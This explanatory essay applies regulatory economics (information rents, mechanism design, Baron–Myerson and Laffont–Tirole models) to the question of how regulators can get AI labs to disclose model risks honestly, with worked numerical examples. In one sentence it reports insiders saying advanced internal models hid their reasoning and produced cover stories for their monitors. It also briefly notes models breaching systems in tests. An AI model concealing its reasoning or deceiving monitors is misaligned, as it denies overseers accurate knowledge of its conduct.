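# Information rents: what regulators must pay AI labs for honest risk disclosure

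## What AI labs know about risk that regulators do not

An information rent is what a regulator must let a firm gain, above the firm's next best option, because the firm knows something the regulator does not. The idea comes from the economics of regulated monopolies. A water company knows what it costs to lay a pipe, but the official who sets its prices has to guess. The company will report the true cost only if it does at least as well as it would by reporting a false one. AI labs that develop frontier models, the most capable of their day, are in much the same position with the governments now trying to regulate them. A lab knows how its models behaved in testing and has a fair idea of what it would cost to make them safer. A regulator learns much of this only if the lab chooses to disclose it.

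Suppose a lab finds in testing, a month before release, that its model can break into well-defended computer networks. Nobody outside the lab knows. The lab can tell the regulator and risk delaying the release, or it can keep quiet and add what safeguards it has time for.

Labs sometimes disclose the risks they find. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each lab had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that both labs had promptly reported them to the US government (Anthropic, 2026). Honesty was comparatively easy in this case because the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and were neither lab's fault.

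Labs find it harder to volunteer bad news about their own products, because the government may act on it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, customer by customer, over security concerns. Two weeks before that request, the government had barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and to comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had apparently heard of a way around Fable's safeguards that Anthropic considered narrow and minor. Whether or not Anthropic was right, other labs could see that reporting a danger might lead the government to restrict their models.

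### Four kinds of private information

Of the labs' secrets, the cost of safety measures is most like the water company's. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The length of the delay is public, but only Anthropic can estimate how much revenue it lost, or how much ground it lost to OpenAI. Anthropic also took a smaller measure with Fable 5, when it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. It wrote that this "carries real costs for us with customers". That may be true, but a regulator thinking of requiring the same from every lab would want a number, and a lab that dislikes the rule has a reason to exaggerate it.

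Labs are tempted to understate how dangerous a model is. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that the labs have struggled to make safe enough to release. Anonymous sources are weak evidence of how dangerous these particular models are, but they are decent evidence that people inside the labs are the ones in a position to know. Even the labs' knowledge is limited, so a lab can report only its best estimate. Some of the sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or had produced a cover story for the humans monitoring them.

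Incidents are easier to pin down because they have dates and often witnesses. In late July 2026 the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this one issue. Constantin (2026) recounts in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the labs disclosed it separately, with Google last, so all five companies knew of the problem before the public had the full account.

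How thoroughly a lab has looked for danger is the hardest of the four to report. Anthropic wrote that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but that total doesn't tell an outsider which attacks the testers tried. Three months later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. That leaves outsiders with even less information about how well the model was tested.

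Search effort also differs in kind from the other secrets, because the lab chooses it. Economists separate hidden information from hidden action, and the standard model of regulation contains both. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole built that model in 1986, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, gives a simple version. A firm's cost is

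$$C = \beta - e$$

where β measures how inefficient the firm's technology is and e is the effort its manager puts into cutting costs. The regulator observes C and neither of the other two, so a low cost may come from good technology or from hard work. A clean safety report poses a similar puzzle: the model may be safe, or the search may have been short. A regulator who rewards clean reports therefore gives labs some reason not to look.

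*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers might report. The list covers test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses, and even cases where a lab's internal procedures failed, but not what the safeguards cost.

### Models that stay inside the company

Regulators know even less about a model that a lab uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the developer's staff use the model for real work but nobody else can use it. Regulators can learn about a released model from user complaints, outside research and press coverage, which the lab doesn't control, but they have no such sources for an internal model.

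A lab's internal model may also be riskier than the one it releases. Labs often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request. They may also let an internal model write code for the company's systems or launch training runs. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that labs had many times not put internal safeguards in place. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in principle, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

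The legal power to demand information does not necessarily help regulators. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would have to know which lab to ask and about which model. They could work that out from how much computing power a lab has used, what the resulting model can do and what staff do with it, but only the lab has those facts. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in technical breach of such a law. Nobody outside the company would find out unless a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the system. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors sit on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug trials, whose protocols companies must submit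 before testing begins.

A regulator that has never heard of a lab's internal AI model knows less than economists usually assume. In the Laffont–Tirole model, the regulator does not know the firm's β but does know the range it comes from, and so can list every answer the firm might give. A regulator cannot make such a list for an AI model it does not know exists.

### The terms of the bargain

Mechanism design is the economics of getting people to reveal what they know. A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that assigns an outcome to every message the participants might send. For example, a regulator might ask each lab whether its new model is dangerous. A lab that answers "safe" may release the model at once, while one that answers "dangerous" must hold it back for three months while it adds safeguards, and gets some compensation.

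The lab's *type* is the fact it knows and the regulator does not. Here, that is whether the model is dangerous, but it could also be the cost of the safeguards. A *transfer* is money paid by either party to the other, such as the compensation here or a fine. The scheme is *incentive compatible* if a lab of either type does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by reporting falsely. It meets the *participation constraint* if the lab does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

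Labs can stay out of the scheme even when it is a law. Under the 2025 bill, for example, the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody, so a lab that keeps the model in-house gives up little besides outside sales.

If the regulator could see the danger, it could order the three-month hold and pay the lab only enough to keep it in the scheme. Because it can't, it must make a lab with a dangerous model at least as well off for telling the truth as it would be for answering "safe". Anything the lab gets beyond what would keep it in the scheme is its information rent, which depends on how much the lab would have earned by lying.

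*Commitment* means the regulator's ability to stick to the announced rule after reading the lab's report. A regulator who learns from the report that a model is dangerous will want to do more than the rule allows, and a lab that foresees this will not answer truthfully.

### Why truthful schemes are enough

A regulator cannot save money by letting labs shade their answers and having officials try to infer the truth. This follows from the revelation principle, a theorem stating that an incentive-compatible scheme, in which participants truthfully report their private information, can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, and the economist Roger Myerson gave the most general one, which also covers hidden actions.

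To prove this, suppose regulators ask for long safety documents. Labs with safe models write detailed ones and get immediate approval, while labs with dangerous models write vague ones and get a light review. Now suppose regulators instead ask each lab, "Is your model dangerous?", and promise the same light review for "yes" and immediate approval for "no". A lab with a dangerous model could have sent a detailed document before, but it chose to send a vague one and get the light review. It therefore prefers "yes" to "no", so it tells the truth and the outcome is the same as before.

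Anyone looking for the best scheme can therefore consider only truthful ones, because no scheme that relies on evasion can beat the best truthful scheme. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the field, cautions that these direct question-and-answer schemes are a device for calculation and do not describe real institutions. It also cautions that a scheme may have other, worse equilibria that participants might settle into instead.

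The example also shows why the regulator's commitment matters. The new scheme works only because the regulator treats an admitted danger no more harshly than it used to treat a concealed one. If officials respond to a "yes" by ordering a recall, the scheme fails and the labs go back to writing vague documents. Anthropic objected to the Fable directive partly on these grounds. It wanted government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

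The principle does not make the truth cheap. In 1979 the economists Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat showed that a regulator who knows the demand for a monopoly's product, but not its costs, can get the firm to set the efficient price by in effect giving it the entire social surplus, which is the product's value to society minus the cost of making it. The firm then has no reason to distort anything, but the public gets none of the surplus. The taxes that fund the payment also distort the rest of the economy. In 1982 David Baron and Myerson asked how a regulator should balance efficiency against the rents it leaves with the firm, and the modern theory starts from their paper.

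### What counts as payment, and who gets to hear

Few governments will want to pay a lab for admitting that its model is dangerous, but they can offer other things the lab values, such as a waived fine, protection from lawsuits or faster approval. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing developers' safety information only with those who contribute their own, which would cost the government almost nothing.

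Regulators can also use licences to screen providers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats AI regulation as a mechanism design problem in which a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, and its test results then determine the highest price it may charge. The scheme is designed so that providers with non-compliant models expect to lose money and stay out, while compliant ones enter. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing (plus a technical condition). Checklists tend to break this rule. Suppose the law requires a score above 70 on each of two tests. A provider has one model that scores 95 and 60 and another that scores 60 and 95. Both models fail, but a service that sends each query to one of them at random averages 77.5 on both tests and passes. The regulator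 must then either license the mixture or write terms that also keep out some compliant providers.

What a regulator must offer for honest disclosure also depends on who receives it. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses promptly and the public later, after consulting officials on what to disclose and when. They are still withholding their methods. Kolt and colleagues would likewise send details of training runs only to government, but would also share risk assessments and incident reports with other developers and independent experts. A lab that reports confidentially avoids the reaction of customers and competitors, so a regulator should be able to offer less for a confidential report than for a public admission. However, fewer people can notice if a confidential report is false.

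A government can also try to investigate the risks itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, whose main instruments include outside evaluators and whistleblower protection. Checking costs money too, and it misses some lies. When is it cheaper to pay a lab for the truth than to check, and how does each approach affect the safety of the models the lab later builds?

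## How an information rent arises and how large it is

A regulator choosing between paying a lab and checking on it has to know what paying would cost. Baron and Myerson (1982) calculated this for a monopoly in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*. Their regulator sets the firm's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. It wants the best expected result for society, but must ensure that the firm neither loses money nor gains by misreporting. The same reasoning gives the price of an honest cost report from a lab if we replace the monopoly's output with the lab's safety work.

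### A lab that knows its own costs

Suppose safety work comes in units that a regulator can count, say weeks of adversarial testing with an outside witness. Each unit costs the lab θ. The lab knows θ, while the regulator knows only that it is either low (θ_L), with probability φ, or high (θ_H). The regulator requires q units and pays a transfer t, so the lab earns

$$t - \theta q$$

on top of what it would get by staying out. The public gets a benefit S(q), which grows with q but more and more slowly. Only the cost is secret here. The regulator can see how much safety it got, which is a generous assumption given how little outsiders know about labs' testing.

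Suppose S(q) = 10q − q²/2, in millions of dollars, and θ is 2 or 4 with equal probability. One more unit of safety is worth 10 − q. A regulator that knew the lab's cost would ask for more safety until the next unit was worth only what it cost. It would ask for 8 units from a low-cost lab and 6 from a high-cost one, and pay them $16 million and $24 million respectively, just enough to cover their costs. The public's net benefit would be $32 million with a low-cost lab and $18 million with a high-cost one, or $25 million on average.

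Suppose the regulator doesn't know the lab's cost, so it asks the lab and promises those same terms. A lab that reports a low cost gets $16 million for 8 units of work, and one that reports a high cost gets $24 million for 6 units. A low-cost lab would claim a high cost, because it could then spend $12 million on the 6 units, collect $24 million and keep the $12 million difference.

### What the low-cost lab must be left with

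The regulator needs a menu that a low-cost lab has no reason to abuse. The menu offers (q_L, t_L) to a lab that reports a low cost and (q_H, t_H) to a lab that reports a high one, and it has to meet four conditions:

$$t_L - \theta_L q_L \ \ge\ t_H - \theta_L q_H \qquad \text{(a low-cost lab does not claim a high cost)}$$

$$t_H - \theta_H q_H \ \ge\ t_L - \theta_H q_L \qquad \text{(a high-cost lab does not claim a low cost)}$$

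$$t_L - \theta_L q_L \ \ge\ 0 \qquad \text{(a low-cost lab takes part)}$$

$$t_H - \theta_H q_H \ \ge\ 0 \qquad \text{(a high-cost lab takes part)}$$

Only two of these bind, meaning that they hold with exact equality in the best menu. A low-cost lab can always take the high-cost terms and do the work more cheaply. If a high-cost lab breaks even on those terms, a low-cost lab makes a profit on them, so its participation is never in doubt. A high-cost lab, for its part, has no wish to pose as a low-cost one, because it would have to do more work at pay meant for someone who does it cheaply. (Adding the two honesty conditions together shows that any workable menu has q_L at least as large as q_H.)

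What remains is to keep the high-cost lab in the scheme and the low-cost lab honest. The regulator will cut payments until both conditions are tight, since any slack is money it could have kept. The high-cost lab then earns exactly nothing, so t_H = θ_H q_H. Putting that into the low-cost lab's honesty condition gives

$$t_L - \theta_L q_L = (\theta_H - \theta_L)\,q_H$$

This is the information rent. It equals the low-cost lab's cost advantage per unit multiplied by the number of units it would produce while pretending to be a high-cost lab. The rent therefore depends on how much safety the regulator demands from a high-cost lab, not on the low-cost lab's own workload, q_L.

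In the example, the rent is 2 × 6 = 12. The regulator can get honest reports and keep its preferred 8 and 6 units by raising the payment for a low-cost report from 16 to 28. It pays the rent half the time, so if it puts no value on the lab's profit, expected welfare falls from 25 to 19.

### Asking for less safety in order to pay less

The regulator can do better than 19 by asking less of the high-cost lab. How far it should go depends on α, the weight it gives to a dollar of lab profit relative to a dollar in the public's hands. After substituting the rent into the regulator's objective, expected welfare is

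$$W = \varphi\big[S(q_L) - \theta_L q_L - (1-\alpha)(\theta_H-\theta_L)q_H\big] + (1-\varphi)\big[S(q_H) - \theta_H q_H\big]$$

Maximising over q_L gives S′(q_L) = θ_L, exactly as if the regulator knew the cost. Maximising over q_H gives

$$S'(q_H) = \theta_H + \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,(1-\alpha)(\theta_H - \theta_L)$$

The regulator should stop requiring more safety from a high-cost lab before the value of the next unit falls to its cost. With φ = 0.5 and α = 0, the right-hand side is 4 + 2 = 6, so the high-cost lab's requirement falls from 6 units to 4 and the low-cost lab's rent falls from 12 to 8.

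| Terms (money in $ millions) | Safety from low-cost lab | Safety from high-cost lab | Payment to low-cost lab | Payment to high-cost lab | Low-cost lab's rent | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the cost | 8 | 6 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 25 |
| Cost secret, same safety levels | 8 | 6 | 28 | 24 | 12 | 19 |
| Cost secret, best menu | 8 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Cost secret, nothing asked of high-cost lab | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

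The regulator gives up some safety that is worth more than it costs because each unit it gives up from the high-cost lab cuts the rent it would owe a low-cost lab by 2. At 6 units, the high-cost lab's last unit is worth 4 and costs 4, so the public loses almost nothing if the regulator gives up a small part of it. At 5 units, the last unit is worth 5 and costs 4, so the public loses 1 if the regulator gives it up. Since the two kinds of lab are equally likely, the saving of 2 still outweighs that loss. At 4 units, the loss rises to 2 and equals the saving, so the regulator has no reason to go lower.

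The low-cost lab still does its full 8 units because no high-cost lab would want the same terms, which pay $24 million for work that would cost a high-cost lab $32 million. Asking the low-cost lab for less would therefore reduce safety without reducing the rent.

Even with the best menu, the public is 5 worse off than if the regulator had known the lab's cost. Of that, 4 is the expected rent (8, paid half the time). The other 1 is lost safety, because the net benefit from a high-cost lab drops from 18 to 16, also half the time. Most of the public's loss in this example is therefore money that moves to the lab. A regulator that cared about the lab's shareholders as much as about the public would count only the lost safety as a loss.

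Such a regulator would not distort anything, because α = 1 removes the extra term from the rule. Armstrong and Sappington's *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (2005) gives the two usual reasons for caring about rent. Baron and Myerson value consumers' money above the firm's. Other economists weigh the two equally but count the damage done by the taxes that fund the payment. Armstrong and Sappington cite Laffont's suggestion that this damage is about 30 cents per dollar raised in developed countries and well over a dollar in less developed ones.

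At 30 cents, with lab profits counted in full, the high-cost lab in the example would do 4.2 units of work rather than the 4.8 that would be best if the regulator knew its cost. Both figures are below 6 because paying for safety out of taxes now costs more. The distortion shrinks from 2 units to 0.6. A rich country that doesn't particularly object to labs making money should accept a fairly small loss of safety and pay most of the rent.

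The rule lowers the high-cost lab's requirement further when the regulator thinks low costs are more likely. If φ rises to 0.75 while α stays at 0, the requirement falls to zero, because the regulator expects to pay the rent three times out of four and to benefit from the high-cost lab's work only one time in four. A high-cost water company would then shut down, but a lab that goes on building models regardless would do so with no extra safeguards. Baron and Myerson's logic is sound on its own terms, but it treats safety as something the public can do without. If going without means a serious accident, S(q) should drop steeply as q approaches zero. If it is steep enough there, the regulator will always require some safeguards.

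### Virtual cost

Labs' costs will rarely take just two values. If θ can lie anywhere in a range, let F(θ) be the probability that a lab's cost is θ or lower, and f(θ) the density at θ. The rule becomes

$$S'(q(\theta)) = \theta + (1-\alpha)\frac{F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}$$

Economists call the right-hand side the virtual cost, which is the lab's real cost plus a charge for the rent that its safety requirement creates for lower-cost labs. If the regulator asks labs with cost θ for one more unit of safety, it must pay them θ for that unit. It must also leave every lower-cost lab one more unit's worth of advantage, or those labs will start to claim that their cost is θ. F(θ) is the share of labs that collect the extra rent and f(θ) is the share that supply the extra safety, so F(θ)/f(θ) is the extra rent per unit of extra safety.

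A lab's rent is now the sum of the requirements on all the labs less efficient than itself:

$$U(\theta) = \int_{\theta}^{\theta_{\max}} q(\tau)\,d\tau$$

If costs are spread evenly between 2 and 4 and α = 0, the virtual cost is 2θ − 2 and the required safety is 12 − 2θ. The most efficient lab again does 8 units of safety and the least efficient does 4, with the others in between. Every lab except the least efficient earns a rent. The most efficient lab's rent is 12, compared with 14 if the regulator required the full-information levels from every lab.

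The rule works as stated if F/f never falls as θ rises, which is true of most standard bell-shaped and flat distributions. If this condition fails, the regulator has to offer identical terms to all labs within some range of costs, and can't tell where in that range each lab's cost lies.

### When a second cost removes the rent

A low-cost lab earns its rent because it is cheaper in every respect than the lab it imitates, but a lab with low unit costs may have high fixed costs. Armstrong and Sappington analyze firms of this kind in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*. A lab with a large permanent safety team could be one, since each additional test is cheap for it but the team's salaries are not.

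In the example, suppose everyone knows that low-cost labs, with a unit cost of 2, must spend 14 more on standing staff than high-cost labs, with a unit cost of 4, and that the regulator covers both kinds of cost. A low-cost lab that claims to be high-cost still gains 12 on its unit costs, but it loses the 14 it would have been reimbursed for its extra staff. A high-cost lab that claims to be low-cost gains 14 for staff it doesn't have, but loses 16 on the 8 units of work. Neither lab gains by lying, so the regulator gets 8 units from the low-cost lab and 6 from the high-cost lab without paying any rent.

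This works for any staffing gap between 12 and 16. Below 12, the low-cost lab goes back to exaggerating its unit costs. Above 16, the high-cost lab starts claiming staff it doesn't have, and the regulator would have to discourage that by asking for more than 8 units from labs that report low unit costs. The gap is unlikely to fall in so narrow a band, but even a gap of 5 cuts the rent on the full-information terms from 12 to 7. A regulator may therefore do better by asking about a lab's whole safety budget than about the price of one measure.

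### When the regulator can see what the lab spends

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator never sees the firm's accounts. Laffont and Tirole (1986) let the regulator see them in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, but it still can't tell whether high costs come from bad technology or slack management.

A regulator that can see a lab's accounts still pays an information rent, but a smaller one. Suppose a safeguard would cost an efficient lab $20 million and an inefficient one $24 million if nobody tried to economise, and the lab is equally likely to be either type. Saving e million dollars takes effort that the managers value at e²/20 million dollars. It is worth saving $10 million, because up to that point each extra million saved takes less than $1 million worth of effort. An efficient lab should therefore report costs of $10 million and an inefficient one $14 million, and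 the regulator could reimburse those costs and add $5 million for the effort.

The efficient lab can do better by letting its costs rise to 14, so that it looks like the other kind of lab. It then has to save only 6, which takes 1.8 of effort, and it keeps the remaining 3.2 of its effort payment. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, call this kind of gain a slack rent, since part of it takes the form of less effort.

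The regulator again reduces the rent by demanding less of the inefficient lab, but here it tolerates waste instead of missing safety. Suppose it accepts a cost of 18 from a lab that claims to be inefficient and pays only 1.8 for effort. The safeguard then costs the regulator 19.8 instead of 19 when the lab is inefficient. An efficient lab would now gain only 1.6 by claiming to be inefficient, so its rent is halved. The regulator therefore loses 0.8 if the lab is inefficient and saves 1.6 if it is efficient, and the two cases are equally likely. At these odds, and with no weight on the lab's gains, 18 is the best cost to accept.

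The regulator does not need to adjust the amount of safety any further. Armstrong and Sappington describe a dichotomy in Laffont and Tirole's results: payments motivate the firm, so the regulator can set output at the level where its value matches the observed cost. For a lab, that means asking for safety until the value of the next unit equals its recorded cost. The public still gets somewhat less safety from an inefficient lab, because the regulator has allowed that lab's costs to rise.

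When a firm could have any of a range of technologies, the regulator can offer a menu of simple contracts, each with a fixed fee and a share of any cost overrun that the firm must bear. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Tirole's award describes how firms choose among them. A producer whose costs are high and hard to change picks generous reimbursement, which gives it little reason to economise, while one that can cut its costs picks a higher price and less reimbursement, which gives it a strong reason to do so. Caillaud and colleagues add that these linear contracts still work when the accounts contain random errors, because the errors average out, whereas a contract that required one exact cost figure would fail.

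A regulator could use this on an AI lab for some costs but not others. Caillaud and colleagues note that accounts are of little use when a firm can move expenses in and out of the regulated project. That could happen at an AI lab, where the same engineers and computing clusters can serve both safety work and product development. Invoices from an outside testing firm would be easier to trust. Much of what labs say they lose through safety measures, such as the sales forgone when Anthropic delayed its next model, never shows up as spending. Baron and Myerson's model is therefore the better guide for delays.

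### Rules that change after the lab has answered

After a lab chooses from the best menu, the regulator may have reason to change the terms. In the first example, a lab that accepts the high-cost terms reveals that its cost is 4, and the regulator gets only 4 units of safety from it when 6 would be worth paying for. The regulator could raise the requirement to 6 and the payment to 24, which would benefit the public and leave the lab no worse off. But if labs expect this change, a low-cost lab will claim a high cost and wait for the better offer, which would earn it 12 instead of the 8 it would get by being honest. Even a change that both sides agree to can therefore ruin the scheme. The regulator can also ruin it by breaking its promise and paying a lab 16 instead of 24 after learning that the lab has low costs.

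Repeated dealings make this harder. Caillaud and colleagues report that if the lab's cost never changes and the regulator can commit permanently, the best plan is to ask once and then use the same menu every year, ignoring what the answer revealed. Few governments could keep that commitment. Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their model to regulators and firms that meet repeatedly, and one of their themes is the ratchet effect, a firm's reluctance to reveal what a regulator could later use to impose stricter terms.

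Suppose the example runs for two years, and the regulator uses in the second whatever it learns in the first. A low-cost lab that admits its cost will earn no profit in year two. If it claims a high cost, it makes $8 million in year one and $12 million in year two, so the regulator has to offer it a $20 million profit in year one to make honesty worthwhile. That means paying $36 million for 8 units of work. But a high-cost lab could then claim a low cost, take the $36 million, spend $32 million on the work and refuse to deal the following year. No payment keeps both kinds of lab honest at these safety levels. The regulator could separate them by cutting the high-cost lab's first-year requirement from 4 units to 2, which gives up still more safety, or it could stop trying to tell them apart.

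The regulator can also avoid paying a rent if the lab signs up before it knows its own costs, perhaps for a model it hasn't designed yet. The regulator can then offer a choice of $22 million for 8 units or $18 million for 6. The lab will gain 6 if its costs turn out low and lose 6 if they turn out high. It expects to break even, it still has no reason to lie, and the public gets the full 25. But a lab with high costs will want to walk away from its loss. Caillaud and colleagues point out that if the firm can go bankrupt or has limited liability, the regulator is in roughly its original position and has to pay the rent. A large lab can absorb a loss on one model, so the idea might still work, but it needs a contract that the lab cannot escape by keeping the model in-house.

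### A regulator that cannot name the odds

The rule for q_H includes φ, the chance that the lab's costs are low, and the continuous version uses the entire distribution of possible costs. A regulator of water companies can estimate these from decades of records on many similar firms. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and their safety costs may change with each model, so any figure for φ would be close to a guess.

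In this example, underestimating the share of labs with low costs reduces welfare less than overestimating it. Suppose the true share is 0.5. A regulator that believes it is 0.25 will ask a high-cost lab for 5.3 units instead of 4, and welfare will fall from 20 to about 19.6. A regulator that believes it is 0.75 will ask a high-cost lab for nothing, and welfare will fall to 16.

In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Guo and Shmaya (2025) compare policies without assigning probabilities to the possible states of the industry. For each state, they calculate the regulator's regret, which is the gap between what it would have achieved with full information and what it does achieve. They then look for the policy that minimizes the largest possible regret. In their model, the regulator oversees a monopoly that sells to customers, and the regulator knows only an upper limit on what any customer would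 pay, not the demand or the monopoly's costs.

The best policy is simple. A regulator that cares only about consumers should cap the firm's average revenue per unit. One that values profit as much as consumers' gains should top up the firm's price to a target level on each unit sold, so that the firm doesn't restrict output, and cap the total subsidy so that it doesn't produce too much. A regulator between these two positions should combine all three instruments. A loose counterpart for safety would be to pay a lab a flat rate for each verified unit of work, up to a total limit, without requiring it to report its costs.

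The same test can be applied to the two-cost example. The regulator's regret is the rent, 2q_H, if the lab's cost is low, and the lost net benefit, (6 − q_H)²/2, if it is high. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at about 2.7 units, where the regret is at most 5.4. With Baron and Myerson's 4 units, it could be as much as 8. So a regulator that refuses to guess the odds asks the high-cost lab for even less safety than one that thinks the two costs equally likely, because at 4 units its largest possible regret comes from overpaying a low-cost lab.

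That result depends on the mild S(q) in the example. If too little safety could lead to a catastrophe, the regret from asking too little would dominate, and the answer would move the other way. Guo and Shmaya's method also needs an upper limit on the product's value, which is hotly disputed for protection against catastrophe. They mention related work by Mishra and Patil (2024), who discard only schemes that another scheme dominates. In the Baron–Myerson setting, every scheme that survives sets a minimum quantity. For a regulator with no reliable odds, the most useful lesson from this literature is probably to require a minimum amount of safety from every lab, whatever it says about its costs. Garrett, at the Toulouse School of Economics, asks how much a regulator can gain from the best contract when it does not know a basic feature of the firm, and finds tight limits on that gain for any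 given level of expected rent.

### One lab, one secret and a budget

Baron and Myerson also let the regulator pay the firm directly, which few governments are likely to do for AI labs. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, rule out such payments and find conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. Similarly, an AI regulator with no budget for payments might set a single standard for all labs. Baron and Myerson's model also leaves out audits, which could expose a false cost report, and rivals, whose costs might help the regulator estimate the firm's true costs.

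The rent also depends on how uncertain the regulator is about the lab's costs, and the regulator can reduce that uncertainty without any disclosure from the lab. If it could establish from public evidence that the high cost was 3 and not 4, the best menu would ask a high-cost lab for 6 units, and the low-cost lab's rent would be 6 instead of 8. The public would get more safety for the same expected spending.

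The formula fits worst when a lab has several secrets at once. Caillaud and colleagues describe work by Rochet on a firm that privately knows two separate costs. The best scheme for such a firm can involve a lottery over whether it may operate at all, which no legislature would pass. A lab's most important secret may also be how dangerous its model is, rather than a cost. A lab that hides this danger stands to gain the sales it makes by passing the model off as safe, and those could be worth far more than the price of a few weeks' testing.

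## When the secret is the danger itself

A low-cost lab earns its information rent by pretending its costs are higher than they are. When the secret is how dangerous a model is, the lab with the dangerous model collects the rent instead, because it wants to pass the model off as safe.

Take again the lab that finds, a month before release, that its model can break into well-defended networks. If it reports this, the regulator will hold the model back for three months while the lab adds safeguards. Suppose each month of delay costs the lab $40 million in sales and the safeguards cost $10 million. Suppose also that a lab that kept quiet would expect to pay $30 million for the accidents its model caused. Honesty then costs the lab 120 + 10 − 30, or $100 million. Call this V, the gain from passing a dangerous model off as safe. (The figure is an illustration and not an estimate.)

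If the regulator cannot check, the lab will report the danger only if the payment for honesty, R, is at least V. A regulator that could see the danger would order the hold and pay nothing, so the whole $100 million is information rent. If one model in ten is dangerous, the regulator should expect to pay $10 million per model. Any chance of catching the lie would reduce the payment required.

The payment also has a ceiling, because a lab with a safe model could claim that it was dangerous. That lab would lose $120 million in sales, but it would have nothing to fix and no accidents to avoid. It stays honest as long as R is at most $120 million, so the regulator can pay between $100 million and $120 million. This range exists only because the lab with the dangerous model expects to pay for some of the harm. If it expected to pay $5 million instead of $30 million, V would rise to $125 million,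 and any payment large enough to get it to disclose the danger would also lead safe labs to claim that their models were dangerous.

In the cost model, the regulator reduced the rent by asking less of the high-cost lab, which made that lab's terms less tempting to copy. Here, a lab with a dangerous model is tempted to claim the terms for a safe one. If the regulator made every model declared safe wait one month, lying would gain the lab two months of sales instead of three, and V would fall from 100 to 60. That would save the regulator $40 million on each dangerous model but cost labs $40 million in sales on each safe one. With nine safe models for every dangerous one, the wait is worthwhile only if the regulator gives those lost sales less than a ninth of the weight it gives its own money, or if the extra month itself makes the models safer.

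V depends on the loss the lab expects, and actual restrictions may be shorter than labs fear. According to *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), the US lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. A regulator with a record of short, predictable restrictions would need to pay labs less for honest disclosure.

### Paying labs for dangerous models

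The payment weakens a lab's incentive to avoid building a dangerous model. With R at $100 million, an honest lab with a dangerous model loses $130 million on the delay and the safeguards and gets $100 million back, so it ends up $30 million worse off than if its model had been safe. If a precaution in training would cut the chance of a dangerous model by 20 percentage points, the lab would spend up to $6 million on it. It would spend up to $26 million if the regulator could see the danger and paid nothing.

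Payment therefore does weaken prevention, as the objection says, but only compared with a regulator that can see the danger. A lab that can lie without getting caught is also only $30 million worse off for having a dangerous model, and it would spend the same $6 million on prevention. Paying exactly V gives the lab the same incentive to be careful as it would have if it could lie successfully. With a payment above $130 million, the lab would profit from the danger.

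A flat payment creates more problems when V differs from lab to lab. A small developer whose model few customers want might lose only $5 million from a three-month hold. A $100 million payment would far exceed that loss, so the developer would report any danger it had, and might create one to collect the payment if it had none.

American conservation law offers a partial parallel. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner may lose the use of land that turns out to have a rare species on it. Polasky, Doremus and Rettig (1997), in *Endangered Species Conservation on Private Land*, argue that this gives landowners reason to lower their land's conservation value and to keep regulators from collecting information, and that compensation corrects many of these incentives. The Cato Institute's *Anti Conservation Incentives* provides evidence for the first claim, citing four studies which found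 that the act's incentives systematically changed landowners' behavior to the detriment of habitat. Cato is a libertarian think tank critical of such rules, but the finding fits the theory.

An AI lab that expects to suffer for what an inspector finds will keep inspectors out, just as a landowner would. Compensation suits AI less well. Paying landowners for rare species encourages them to have more, which is the point of the law, but paying labs for dangerous models would encourage them to build more of those, which nobody wants.

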